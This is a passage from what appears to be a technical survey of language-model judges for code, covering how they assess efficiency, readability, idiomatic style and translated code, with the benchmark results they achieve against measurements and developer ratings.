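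A statistically significant difference can still be small, so it makes sense to set a minimum difference in advance. Among the 94 solutions that were reliably faster, the average improvement ranged from 6.6% to 27.1%, depending on the benchmark. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which covers data science code, counts a program as faster only if it beats the other by at least 10%.

Repeated runs on a fixed machine reduce the noise. *FasterPy* (2025) runs each test four times and discards the first run, which can be slow because the processor hasn't yet loaded the data into its cache. Gong and colleagues assigned each program to a single processor core and averaged five runs, which typically kept the variation below 3%. Niu and colleagues timed each program ten times on a simulated processor to avoid interference from other activity on a real machine.

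Models also need to be compared on the same tasks. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen, 2025) explains that some weaker models look more efficient on EffiBench, an earlier Python benchmark, because they solve only the simpler problems. Niu and colleagues included only problems that every model had solved. This is fair but discards many problems, leaving 70 of 164 from HumanEval and none of the hard ones from LeetCode, a programming practice site. *DSEffi-Bench* compares models two at a time on the tasks both solved, which keeps more of the data. GPT-5.4 was at least 10% faster in 45.9% of its comparisons on average, and at least 10% slower in 23.7%.

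*EFFIBENCH-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more careful setups. The benchmark has 623 competition problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go, with 100 tests per problem. Each program runs in an isolated environment on its own processor core, with a limit of ten seconds and 1,024 MiB of memory, while a profiler samples its memory use every 0.1 milliseconds. The benchmark records run time, peak memory and memory use added up over the whole run. A program that holds 100 MB for ten seconds has the same peak as one that holds 100 MB for one second, but ten times the total.

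The time score for a problem compares the model's program with the fastest human solution:

score = min(1, human time / model time), or 0 if the program fails any test

A correct program that takes twice as long scores 0.5. Qing and colleagues report that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, reaches only about 62% of human efficiency. But that average includes the zeros for failed programs. Dividing each average by the model's pass rate gives its score on the programs that worked:

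| Model | Programs that passed | Published time score | Time score, passing programs only | Peak memory score, passing programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 62.2% | 88% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8% | 61.3% | 84% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% | 60% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 24.5% | 56% | 98% |

Qwen3-32B's working programs were much closer to human speed than the headline figure suggests. The models differ widely in run time but hardly at all in peak memory, perhaps because the language's own software accounts for much of the memory a short program uses. These columns still don't compare the models on the same problems, because each model solved a different set.

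The human baseline uses the fastest known solution for time and the one with the lowest peak memory use for memory. These can be different programs, so a full score on both may be impossible. Where a language had no human solution, Qing and colleagues had the model o3-mini translate one from another language. They told it to keep the algorithm the same, but a slow translation would still make the tested models' code look more efficient than it is.

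Efficiency scores also vary by language. DeepSeek-R1 passed about as often in Java as in Python, but its time score on passing programs was 71% in Java and 90% in Python. A judge that learned to assess speed from Python examples may need different standards for Java.

### Asking judges which program is faster

Seo, Baek and Hwang (2024) ran an early direct test of judges in *Rethinking Code Refinement*, using pairs that each contained a Python or C++ program and an edited version of it. Some edits came from people, and others from a DeepSeek Coder model prompted to make the program more efficient. The model's edits made programs at least 10% slower about as often as they made them at least 10% faster, so an "optimised" version is not necessarily an improvement.

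Seo and colleagues had judges pick the faster of two programs without running either one, a task on which guessing would score 50%. They also trained a DeepSeek Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters on pairs of programs with known run times.

| Judge | All pairs | Pairs differing by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, untrained, best of four prompts | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 55.4% |
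| GPT-4o | 57.75% | 62.49% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, trained | 64.42% | 72.86% |

The right-hand column is more reliable, because timing noise can determine which of two programs with nearly equal run times counts as faster. Even in that column, GPT-4o was wrong more than a third of the time. It was right more often on Python (66%) than on C++ (60%).

Training helped a lot, but mainly on edits like those in the training data. The trained model was right on 80% of the Python pairs where a person had written both versions, and on 61% of those where a model had written both. When Seo and colleagues used a different code model, Granite, to produce the edits, accuracy on model-written code was 49%. Someone who wants a judge for model-written code should therefore test it on code from the model they use.

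Judges do much better when the difference is large. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built 352 pairs from solutions with clearly different performance. They labelled the faster one by counting the instructions the processor executed, which is steadier than timing but excludes time spent waiting for memory. Mistral Large 2 chose correctly 81.2% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 79.9%. The majority vote of three developers was correct 74.9% of the time, with each developer spending about nine minutes on average on efficiency and security tasks. Both models did worse on correctness, at 65.8%. Liu and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, so some of the difference from Seo and colleagues' results may be due to the models rather than the pairs.

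Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *NoFunEval*, used a stricter scoring rule. They named a quality, such as run time or maintainability, and asked the judge to choose the better of two programs. They then asked again with the order of the programs swapped, and counted the answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first program would score zero.

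| Judge | Run time | Latency | Memory, energy or bandwidth | Finding the buggy program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.9% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.9% | 36.2% | 35.3% | 69.5% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 55.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 8.5% |

If the judge's two answers were independent, a score of 55% would mean that each was right about 74% of the time. GPT-4 scored below random guessing on run time, so it must often have changed its answer with the order or preferred the slower program both times. The published scores don't separate these errors. GPT-4 scored 95.7% on finding bugs under the same scoring rule, so the format wasn't the problem. Although it judged run time poorly, GPT-4 made slow programs 2.4 times as fast on average when given hints about what to change.

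The run-time pairs in this benchmark have measured differences. The latency and resource pairs come from changes meant to improve those qualities in Android apps, and nobody timed them for the benchmark. A wrong answer on these pairs means that the judge disagreed with the developer's intention, which probably matches how the code would perform on a phone.

Few tests cover models from 2025 and 2026. In the most recent large one, Paul and colleagues tested reward models, which give each candidate a numerical score and mostly serve to train other models. Many existing reward models chose the correct program more than 80% of the time but the faster one between about 50% and 67% of the time. Athene-RM-70B, one of the best, scored 87.7% on correctness and 67.1% on speed. The 32-billion-parameter model that Paul and colleagues trained on several criteria scored 94.3% on correctness and 85.0% on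 speed.

That is good evidence that training can improve efficiency judgments, although the training data included pairs from some of the same contest collections as the test. The model's 95.2% on memory is weaker evidence because those pairs come from code changes intended to save memory, most of them confirmed only by language models reading the code. The score therefore doesn't show how well the model predicts measured memory use.

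Reward models also differ from general-purpose judges that can reason at length before answering. Reasoning greatly improved judges' verdicts on correctness, and it may well do the same for efficiency, particularly for working out how run time or memory use grows with input size. Until someone tests this, users can check a judge by timing a few dozen pairs of their own programs, presenting each pair in both orders, and reporting the results separately for large and small differences in run time.

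### Why a correctness score can't stand in for efficiency

Judges' verdicts on correctness have much more evidence behind them than their verdicts on efficiency, but a model that usually writes correct code may not write efficient code. Gong and colleagues tested this with 28 models translating programs among C++, Java and Python. They started with 2,828 tasks and kept 1,000 on which correct translations differed noticeably in time or memory. Each task has ten ordinary tests for correctness and ten demanding ones for efficiency.

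Their time score places a translation between the slowest and fastest of about 23 reference translations:

score = (slowest time − translation's time) / (slowest time − fastest time)

Times outside the range are scored as if they were at the nearest end, and the memory score works the same way. One extremely slow reference can inflate the other scores. If the fastest reference takes 0.02 seconds and the slowest takes 11.2, a translation that takes 0.04 seconds scores 99.8%, even though it takes twice as long as the fastest.

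Across the 28 models, the share of correct translations correlated with the time score on those translations at −0.54, and models that were correct more often tended to write slower code. The correlation with the memory score was positive, at 0.57. Based on the squared correlations, correctness accounts for 29% of the variance between models in time scores and 33% in memory scores.

Claude 4 in its thinking mode was correct most often, at 95.5%, but its correct translations had an average time score of 51.9%. CodeLlama 34B Instruct was correct 69.3% of the time, and its average time score was 60.9%. Weaker models could score higher partly because the tasks they solve are easier, so Gong and colleagues also compared the 16 models that passed at least 85% of the time, using only the 613 tasks that all 16 had solved. The correlations were similar, at −0.51 for time and 0.64 for memory.

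These correlations are across models, so a weak one doesn't rule out a stronger correlation among the programs a single model writes. But a correctness score is not enough to judge efficiency, because two correct programs can differ greatly in run time. For example, two models translated the same C++ program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers into Python. Both translations passed the small tests in 0.02 seconds. With inputs above two billion, one still took 0.02 seconds, but CodeLlama's took 11.2 seconds because the model had moved a step that belonged inside the loop to a place outside it.

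Overall, 23.5% of the correct translations used more than twice the time or memory of the best one for the task. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary code, because Gong and colleagues removed tasks on which efficiency hardly varied.

They also examined 327 inefficient translations by hand. About 66% used a poor equivalent for something in the original program, such as replacing Java's `HashMap` with C++'s `std::map`, which has slower lookups, instead of the closer match, `std::unordered_map`. Another 22% handled memory wastefully, for example by storing ordinary integers as `BigInteger` objects in Java. The remaining 12% used a worse algorithm or missed an efficient feature of the new language. In that last group the average slowdown was 372-fold but the median was only 3.2-fold, so a few extreme cases account for most of the average. A judge could look for all of these causes in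 the code, but distinguishing a 3-fold slowdown from a 500-fold one would require running the program on large inputs.

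## Judging readability and idiomatic style

How easy a program is to read depends on the reader, whereas its running time can be measured with a clock. Tools can check the aspects of readability and idiomatic style that follow written rules. Judging the rest requires a reader, and a language-model judge is most useful if it can take that reader's place.

| Aspect | What a tool can check | What needs a reader |
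|---|---|---|
| Names | Case convention, length, use of dictionary words | Whether the name describes what the variable holds |
| Layout | Line length, indentation, spacing | Whether blank lines separate the steps of the algorithm |
| Comments | Whether there are any, and how many | Whether they are true and add anything |
| Structure | Function length, nesting depth, unused variables | Whether each function does one sensible job |
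| Idiom | Known patterns, such as a loop that could be a comprehension | Whether the construct suits the task and the project |

*Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (Simões and Venson, 2025) describes the limits of static analysis tools. The tools measure documentation as a percentage of the code, and check names for length and dictionary words but not for meaning.

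*Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) defines readable code by high comment density, well-established naming conventions and low cyclomatic complexity, a count of the program's branches. Adding a comment to every line that repeats what the line does would increase comment density, but most readers would find the comments annoying.

### What the RACE benchmark measures

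Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correctness*, introduced RACE, a benchmark of readability, maintainability, correctness and efficiency. For readability, it gives a model short Python tasks from HumanEval with an added instruction about style:

- **Length:** at most 60 characters per line and 20 lines per function, or looser limits of 70 and 30 or 79 and 40.
- **Naming:** camel case (`itemCount`) or snake case (`item_count`) for functions, variables or both.
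- **Comments:** a description of each function, or a comment on every line.

RACE then parses the answer into a syntax tree of functions, statements and names. It uses fixed rules and text patterns to measure the lengths, classify the names and distinguish comments on functions from comments on lines.

These checks are fast and repeatable, but they miss most of what makes code readable. Version A of the running example passes the strictest length limit because its longest line has 33 characters and the function has 13 lines, while version B fails because its return statement is 64 characters long. Renaming A's three lists `a1`, `a2` and `a3` would still satisfy snake case, and a wrong comment counts as much as a helpful one.

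RACE also rewards camel case in one task and snake case in another. This is a reasonable test of whether a model follows a project's rules, but asking for camel case doesn't make it more readable. Models did best when the prompt asked for the style they usually produce. CodeLlama and WizardCoder models, for example, followed requests for camel case less than 30% of the time.

An answer gets credit only if it is both correct and compliant. GPT-4o scored 63.2% on length, but that figure doesn't show how many of the remaining answers were too long and how many were wrong. Zheng and colleagues report that readability scores correlate with correctness at more than 0.85 across 28 models, and conclude that readability is a critical indicator of code quality. Much of this correlation comes from the scoring, since a model that gets half the tasks wrong can't score above 50% on readability.

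For maintainability, RACE uses an established formula, the maintainability index, which has a minimum of 0:

index = 100 × [171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)] / 171

V measures the program's size in operators and operands, G is its cyclomatic complexity, L is its number of lines and C is the percentage of comment lines. Halving the number of lines raises the index by about 6.6 points if nothing else changes. Among the 28 models, a CodeLlama model that was correct 19.2% of the time had the highest average, 85.3. o1-mini, which was correct most often, had the lowest, 64.4. Short, incomplete programs probably explain part of this difference.

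### How well judges match developers

Some studies of how models judge readability involve no developers. Simões and Venson had nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score 12 Java classes from 0 to 100. They then removed the comments, replaced the names with obscure ones, or fixed problems flagged by the static analysis tool SonarQube, and asked for new scores. All nine models responded to the changes. But Simões and Venson compared the scores with SonarQube and an older readability classifier, so the results can't show whether the scores match developers' opinions. Scores also varied in between 9% and 15% of the repeated evaluations, whereas a linter would give the same result each time.

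The most useful recent comparison of model and human judgments is *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026). Wang and Barr had GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score 1,100 pieces of code from six sets of human ratings, averaging three scores from each model for each piece. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the human ratings. For comparison, it includes a 2011 formula that uses only a program's number of lines, its size in operators and operands, and how varied its tokens are.

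| Ratings | Code | Raters | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2011 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP | 17 Java programs | 2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Buse | 100 Java snippets | 121 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Scalabrino | 200 Java methods | 9 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Dorn | 360 snippets in Java, Python and CUDA | Over 5,000, each rating some | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Schnappinger | 304 Java classes | Experts | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
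| JetBrains | 119 Java snippets | Developers' votes | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Average | | | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

On average, a leading 2026 model did barely better than a formula based on three simple measurements. The gap is small mostly because of the Buse snippets, on which the formula was developed. Without them, the averages are 0.60 for GPT-6.1, 0.55 for DeepSeek and 0.48 for the formula. This gives the judges a clear lead, although the MBJP result is based on only 17 programs.

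A typical human rater's agreement with the group is a fairer standard for a model than a perfect score. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports that individual raters' scores in the Buse and Dorn studies correlated at around 0.5 with the average rating. GPT-6.1 therefore matched the average about as well as a typical rater on Dorn's snippets, but much less well on Buse's.

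One of the Buse snippets has three statements, the last of which is a long chain of calls. Its 121 raters gave it an average of 2.6 out of 5, which put it in the bottom sixth of the set. GPT-6.1's explanation listed the long final call, a variable named `p`, and unexplained numbers and Boolean arguments. It still gave the snippet 18 out of 20. The explanation was reasonable, but the score hardly reflected it, so a judge's list of problems may be worth keeping even when its scores are unreliable.

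Both judges were much better at detecting deliberate damage. Wang and Barr took 100 Java and 100 Python classes from well-known projects and made 13 kinds of change intended to reduce readability, such as scrambling names, removing comments and inserting unrelated code. GPT-6.1 gave the damaged version a lower score in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. For Java classes with worse names, it did so in 99.0% of cases, compared with 23.7% for the readability classifier that Simões and Venson had used. The gap was much smaller for damaged layout, where GPT-6.1 reached 100% and the classifier 96.9%.

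This experiment is much easier than rating ordinary code, because the judge only has to give a class a lower score after someone has made it obviously worse. A judge could pass this test and still be unable to rank two reasonable programs the way developers would.

Wang and Barr also built a linear scoring formula from 11 measurements, some of them produced by small language models. It averaged 0.63 on the human ratings. Its lead of about 0.1 over the judges probably overstates its advantage on new code, because Wang and Barr chose the measurements using all six datasets, while the judges were not tailored to those datasets.

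More detailed prompts may help a little. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten older models on 656 snippets from the Buse, Dorn and Scalabrino datasets. Some prompts listed six aspects on which developers tend to agree, such as nesting, a clear purpose and one action per line. These prompts brought scores closer to human ratings in structured settings such as test code, and the explanations covered more of what developers look for, but the scores also varied more.

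### Why disagreement among developers limits the evidence

If nine developers rate a function and five call it readable, two neutral and two unreadable, a judge that gives one label can match at most five of these ratings, however much the judge is improved.

Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit for the Scalabrino and Buse ratings in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*. They compared each developer's own labels with those of a hypothetical model that always gives the majority's label. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

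| | Scalabrino | Buse |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's label | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Classifier trained on other developers' labels | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.35 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o's 0.35 looks poor next to 1 but less so next to 0.53. However, it called too much code neutral. It found only 13% of the "unreadable" labels in one set and 16% in the other, and those are the ones a team would most want to know about. Even when Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o three examples of each developer's ratings, it did no better than the classifier overall.

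Part of the disagreement is noise. Vitale and colleagues sampled 384 pairs of ratings from each of the Buse and Scalabrino sets, with both ratings in a pair from the same developer, and looked in the code for an explanation of the ratings. They found no rational explanation for 32% of the Buse pairs and 23% of the Scalabrino pairs. In one unexplained pair, a developer had rated two very similar snippets differently.

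Averaging many ratings removes much of this noise. If raters' errors are independent, a standard result from psychological testing gives the highest correlation that a judge can be expected to reach with the average of k raters:

limit = √[k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)]

Here r is the average correlation between two raters. If a typical rater correlates at 0.5 with the average of a very large group, r is about 0.25. The limit is then 0.63 with two raters, 0.87 with nine and 0.99 with 121.

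Noise therefore can't explain why GPT-6.1 reached only 0.21 on the Buse snippets. Those raters, mostly computer science students, must have had a fairly consistent standard, since a formula based on size and variety could match their average at 0.75. The judges seem to have applied a different one. The snippets are fragments, some missing closing brackets, so a team may not care much about matching students' reactions to them. But the team would still need evidence from its own developers before deciding the judge's standard is better.

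Who the raters are also affects how much they agree. For *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), the source of the JetBrains ratings, Java developers of varying experience labeled code written by a model. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.14 overall and only 0.16 among the most advanced developers. For *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, the same team then recruited developers with similar backgrounds who had all contributed regularly to a particular codebase, and their agreement on readability was 0.78. The two studies used different statistics, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but shared experience is a plausible reason for it.

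*Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) also attributes conflicting human ratings of readability and style to ambiguous guidelines. A team setting up a judge should ask a few of the code's future maintainers to rate a sample using written guidelines, then calculate their agreement before looking at the judge's scores. If the maintainers can't agree, the sample can't show whether the judge is any good.

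### Who decides what is idiomatic

No single authority defines idiomatic style. PEP 8 covers some questions for Python, but experienced programmers and each project's maintainers decide the rest. In their style prompt, Weyssow and colleagues ask whether code follows the norms "specific to the programming language", but they don't mention the language version or the project. In their readability prompt, they ask whether people of varying technical backgrounds can understand the code. These two standards can favour different programs, as with versions B and A.

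Conventions differ between languages. `getCount` is an ordinary method name in Java, while a Python programmer would write `get_count` or read the value directly. A judge that has learned one language's conventions could easily apply them to code in another. Idiomatic use of the target language is a particular concern for translated code.

What counts as idiomatic also changes with the language version. Version B relies on `Counter` keeping items in the order they were first added, which Python has guaranteed only since 3.7. On Python 3.5, the same line could return the right items in the wrong order. The prompt should therefore state which Python version the code has to run on, especially because a model's training data includes many years of older code.

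Projects have conventions of their own. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task for which the human solution called the project's own function, `match_file_by_prefix`, while the models used Python's built-in `startswith`. Both work, and `startswith` is good Python, but a judge that sees only the new code can't tell that the project already had a function for this purpose. Including the project's style guide and a few neighbouring files in the prompt might help the judge notice.

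A linter can enforce the part of idiom that somebody has written down as a pattern. Ruff, a popular linter for Python, has an optional rule that flags loops that a list comprehension could replace. Applied to version A, it would suggest replacing the last loop with this line:

```python
result = [item for item in seen if item in repeated]
```

The line is more idiomatic, but the function still builds three lists and searches them repeatedly. An experienced Python programmer would probably use a `Counter` instead. A judge can suggest this because it can recognise the purpose of the whole function. But it may also suggest a `Counter` for a project whose items aren't hashable, which would break the program.

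Direct comparisons of judges with idiom detectors such as linters are hard to find. A useful one would have experienced developers mark unidiomatic code in a real project, then count how many of those places the linter and the judge each find and how many false alarms each raises. Until such results are available, it makes sense to run the linter first and use the judge only for what the linter can't check.

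### The style of model-written code

Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared Python code from GPT-4 and four smaller code models with the human solutions in CoderEval. They started with 1,557 different solutions that had passed all their tests, but when they read the code, they found that 286 were wrong. They removed those, along with 73 solutions with no style differences and 19 with redundant code, which left 1,179 to study.

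The study found 24 kinds of style difference between model and human code, from spacing and names to loops and error handling. The share of correct solutions that differed in style from the human one ranged from 66% for CodeLlama to 90% for GPT-4. The most common difference was in which functions the code called. The models also used fewer blank lines to separate steps and tended to build lists with ordinary loops where people used list comprehensions. GPT-4 wrote more useful comments than the human authors had.

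Model-written code can differ in style from human code without being worse. Two experienced programmers compared each model solution with the human one and rated the model's code as equally or more readable 89.5% of the time. Their agreement on readability, before they discussed their disagreements, was a kappa of 0.63. Agreement on conciseness was higher (0.79), perhaps because unnecessary variables and steps are easier to point to than a lack of clarity. Wang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that human-written code is not a gold standard for style.

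Current models write better code than these did, and their style may have changed too. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that newer models' code was generally about as readable as human code, and often slightly more so. The advantage was clearer on real-world tasks than on LeetCode problems.

It is less clear whether judges prefer the style that models produce. None of these studies tested this directly, but the rubrics are one reason to suspect it. A rubric that rewards comments, like the readability rubric by Weyssow and colleagues, would favour a model that comments heavily over a person who doesn't, even if developers found both programs equally clear.

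The other reason is predictability. Several measurements in Wang and Barr's formula use surprisal, the negative of the token log-probability described earlier. An unexpected name or value has high surprisal and lowers the readability score. This often makes sense, because a misleading name is usually an unexpected one. But a language model writes code by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its code should tend to have low surprisal, particularly when a similar model measures it. A prompted judge doesn't calculate surprisal explicitly, but it could similarly favor familiar-looking code.

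The authorship experiment proposed earlier for correctness verdicts would also work here if developers rated the same programs as the judges. If developers rated human-written and model-written programs equally but the judge scored the model-written ones a point higher, the judge would have a preference that developers don't share. Without the developers' ratings, a higher score for model-written code might mean that the code is more readable.

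### What passing tests says about style

Tests don't check how a program is written. They can't show that program B is more idiomatic than program A, because both return the same answers for any list of numbers.

Good style is equally weak evidence that a program works. Versions B and C are more idiomatic than A, but only A handles every input in the earlier table. If the project must accept lists of lists, replacing A with B to improve the style will introduce a bug.

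The relationship looks stronger when researchers compare whole models. *Beyond Pass@k*, which draws on reviews by 120 developers, combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review in one score. Across six models, this score correlated at 0.92 with the share of tasks each solved on its first attempt. With only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. Even a reliable correlation would only mean that better models tend to write both more correct and more readable code, and it wouldn't help anyone decide which of two passing programs is easier to read.

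Asking a model for better style can also make its code less correct. Wang, Jiang and colleagues took 20 tasks that DeepSeek Coder 6.7B could solve and added style instructions to the prompt in four ways. With the original prompt, 67% of its solutions were correct. When the instructions came before the function, 57.5% were correct with a short version and 68.5% with a detailed one, but when they came at the end of the function's description, the figures fell to 37.5% and 39%. Three of the four prompts slightly improved readability. Anyone who has a model rewrite code to get a higher style score from a judge therefore needs to rerun the tests.

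## Judging translated code and code summaries

Anyone judging translated code can settle most questions about what it should do by running it and the original on the same input and comparing the outputs. A code summary can't be run, so it can only be checked against the code it describes and the opinions of people who read it.

The criteria differ accordingly:

| What is judged | Criterion | Question | What could check it |
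|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Preserved behaviour | Does it do what the original does on every permitted input? | Running both programs |
| Translation | Readability and idiomatic usage | Would an experienced programmer of the new language write it this way? | Linters, and developers who use that language |
| Summary | Content adequacy | Does it cover what a reader needs to know about the code? | Developers' ratings |
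| Summary | Consistency | Is everything it states true of the code? | Comparing each statement with the code |
| Summary | Conciseness | Is it free of unnecessary information? | Developers' ratings |
| Summary | Fluency | Is it easy to read and understand? | Developers' ratings |

Efficiency can be a further criterion for translations, since one with the right outputs may still run hundreds of times slower than it should.

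### Running a translation against its original

Someone normally has to write down the expected outputs for a test. For a translation, an evaluator can get them by running the original program, and can therefore test as many generated inputs as time allows. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes systems that use random inputs to test translations from C to Rust, a newer language designed to prevent memory errors.

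In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) describe a more controlled version. Each test records the program's arguments and input, along with its expected output, error messages and return code. Some tests also compare the files the program creates or changes. As with other tests, matching outputs are evidence only for the inputs tried.

The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined. Okhravi and colleagues still treat the compiled C program's output as correct when this happens, but they currently exclude such cases from automatic scoring.

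A judge that doesn't run the code has to work out from the text whether two programs behave alike. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, using human-written solutions to competition problems in C++, Java and Python. They treated two passing solutions to the same problem as equivalent, and a passing and a failing one as different. When the two programs were in different languages, o4-mini recognised 81 to 85% of the equivalent pairs and 87 to 93% of the different ones. It did about as well when both were in the same language. Mistral 7B, a small open model, called almost every pair equivalent.

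Error rates varied widely with problem difficulty, which these averages don't show. On same-language pairs, o4-mini wrongly accepted 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs from the easiest problems and 33.3% from the hardest. When Sun and colleagues asked it about 900 pairs three times each, its answer changed on 18% of them. It was also more likely to accept a wrong program whose structure resembled the correct one. This could be a bigger problem for translations, which tend to follow the original much more closely than these independently written solutions followed each other.

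Newer judges did better on some of the hard cases. Sun and colleagues took 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong and gave them to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models were right on 19 pairs and both were wrong on 24. Some of these apparent errors were due to wrong labels in the benchmark, so the judges' true accuracy was probably a little higher.

### When faithful and idiomatic translations conflict

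This C function returns the whole number halfway between two others:

```c
int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

Most Python programmers would translate it like this:

```python
def midpoint(low, high):
    return (low + high) // 2
```

The two functions differ on negative numbers. Integer division in C rounds towards zero, while `//` in Python rounds down. For −4 and 1, the sum is −3, so the C function returns −1 and the Python function returns −2. Writing `int((low + high) / 2)` would preserve the behaviour, but it looks clumsy, and a reviewer might well introduce the bug by changing it to `//` for simplicity.

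If the program only uses the function for positions in a list, which are never negative, the idiomatic version is also faithful. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether the old rounding matters. The function alone doesn't show which inputs are possible, so the judge's prompt should state them and say that behaviour takes priority over style.

A translation can often be idiomatic and still do what the original program does. Okhravi and colleagues compare two Rust translations of a C program that prints "Hello World". Both print the same text. The idiomatic one has three lines and uses Rust's own print command. The other, from a rule-based translator called C2Rust, is much longer and calls C's print function from a block marked `unsafe`, where the compiler allows operations whose safety it can't check.

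In other cases, the requirements rule out the idiomatic version. A translated library that has to replace a C library without changes to the programs that call it must keep the same function names and data types, which requires some unsafe code. A judge that isn't given this requirement will mark the code down for something the translator couldn't avoid. Okhravi and colleagues also describe a translation that writes out the digits of π instead of using Rust's constant, so that its arithmetic matches the C program's exactly. Rust's linter, Clippy, flags this, but they accept the exception because a comment in the code explains it.

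Okhravi and colleagues' rubric for idiomatic style has six parts, including how the code handles errors and whether its loops look like Rust or like C. The rubric is meant for human reviewers, so it provides no evidence about language-model judges, but one of its instructions would be worth trying in a judge's prompt. Reviewers read the C code and agree on how a skilled Rust programmer would translate it before they look at the translation. The researchers don't rely on linter counts alone, partly because a translator can switch off warnings for a whole project.

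*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) avoids the conflict between correctness and idiomatic style with a system that replaces translated functions one at a time with more idiomatic versions and requires the program to keep passing its tests throughout. A judge used in such a process would only need to compare the style of programs that already pass the tests.

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) tests its judge by creating three versions of each translation, each worse than the last, and checking whether the judge scores them in that order. This test needs no new human ratings, but it is easy, like the earlier test with deliberately damaged code.

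### One method, three tasks

The study by Wang and colleagues is the best evidence on how much the task being judged matters, because it used the same method for translation, code generation and summarization. For each task, they collected 150 responses, three to each of 50 problems, from a pool of 12 open code models released in 2023 and 2024. Two people scored every response from 1 to 5 on two aspects and then gave an overall score, which didn't have to be the average of the two.

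Translations and summaries were each assessed on two aspects. The first was consistency with the original code. The second was readability, along with idiomatic usage for translations.

The table shows Pearson correlations with the average of the two overall human scores. The correlations are multiplied by 100, so 81.32 means 0.8132. METEOR and ROUGE-L are reference-based metrics. METEOR matches individual words with those in a reference answer, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

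| Method | Translation | Generation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ten responses per prompt, five rounds (BatchEval) | 81.32 | 63.04 | 22.46 |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 79.11 | 57.02 | 23.15 |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 answers (G-Eval) | 77.14 | 63.05 | 26.19 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, one answer | 70.27 | 68.51 | 18.10 |
| ChrF++ | 34.23 | 64.92 | 44.65 |
| METEOR | 31.79 | 65.55 | 40.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 28.57 | 57.62 | 47.01 |

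The best judge scored much higher than the best metric on translation (81.32 against 34.23), slightly higher on generation (68.51 against 65.55) and much lower on summarization (26.19 against 47.01). Asking GPT-4o repeatedly or in batches cost more and usually helped only a little.

Wang and colleagues describe the judges' results on translation and generation as near-human. A fair test of this is how well a third person would match the average of the two raters. If that person agreed with each of them as well as they agreed with each other, the expected correlation would be:

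expected = r / √[(1 + r) / 2]

With r as the correlation between the two raters, this gives 0.89 for translation, 0.84 for generation and 0.79 for summarization. The best judge came fairly close on translation, at 0.81, but was further off on generation and very far off on summarization.

The gap between judges and metrics on translation is partly due to the references. The programs came from Rosetta Code, which collects solutions to the same tasks in many languages, so each "reference translation" was a separate solution that could be organised quite differently from the original. Models tend to translate line by line, so a good translation could share little text with the reference. The references were more useful for generated code, because those tasks depended heavily on calling the right functions from a particular project.

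### What the translation result leaves open

Wang and colleagues compared only the overall scores, so the correlation of 0.81 doesn't validate the judge's scores for idiomatic usage. If the raters' overall scores mostly reflected whether a translation preserved the original's behaviour, a judge could match them well without being able to assess idiom. The raters had scored both aspects, so Wang and colleagues could have tested this by correlating the scores for each aspect separately.

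They also did not run the translations. The human raters scored the code by reading it, so a bug that both they and the judge missed counted as agreement.

One published case shows both problems. A short C program uses a fixed formula to generate "random" numbers from a starting value, or seed, of 675248, so it prints the same five numbers every time, beginning with 959861. The Python translation sets a variable called `seed` to 675248 but never uses it. It calls `random.randint(0, 1000000)` instead, so its numbers change from run to run.

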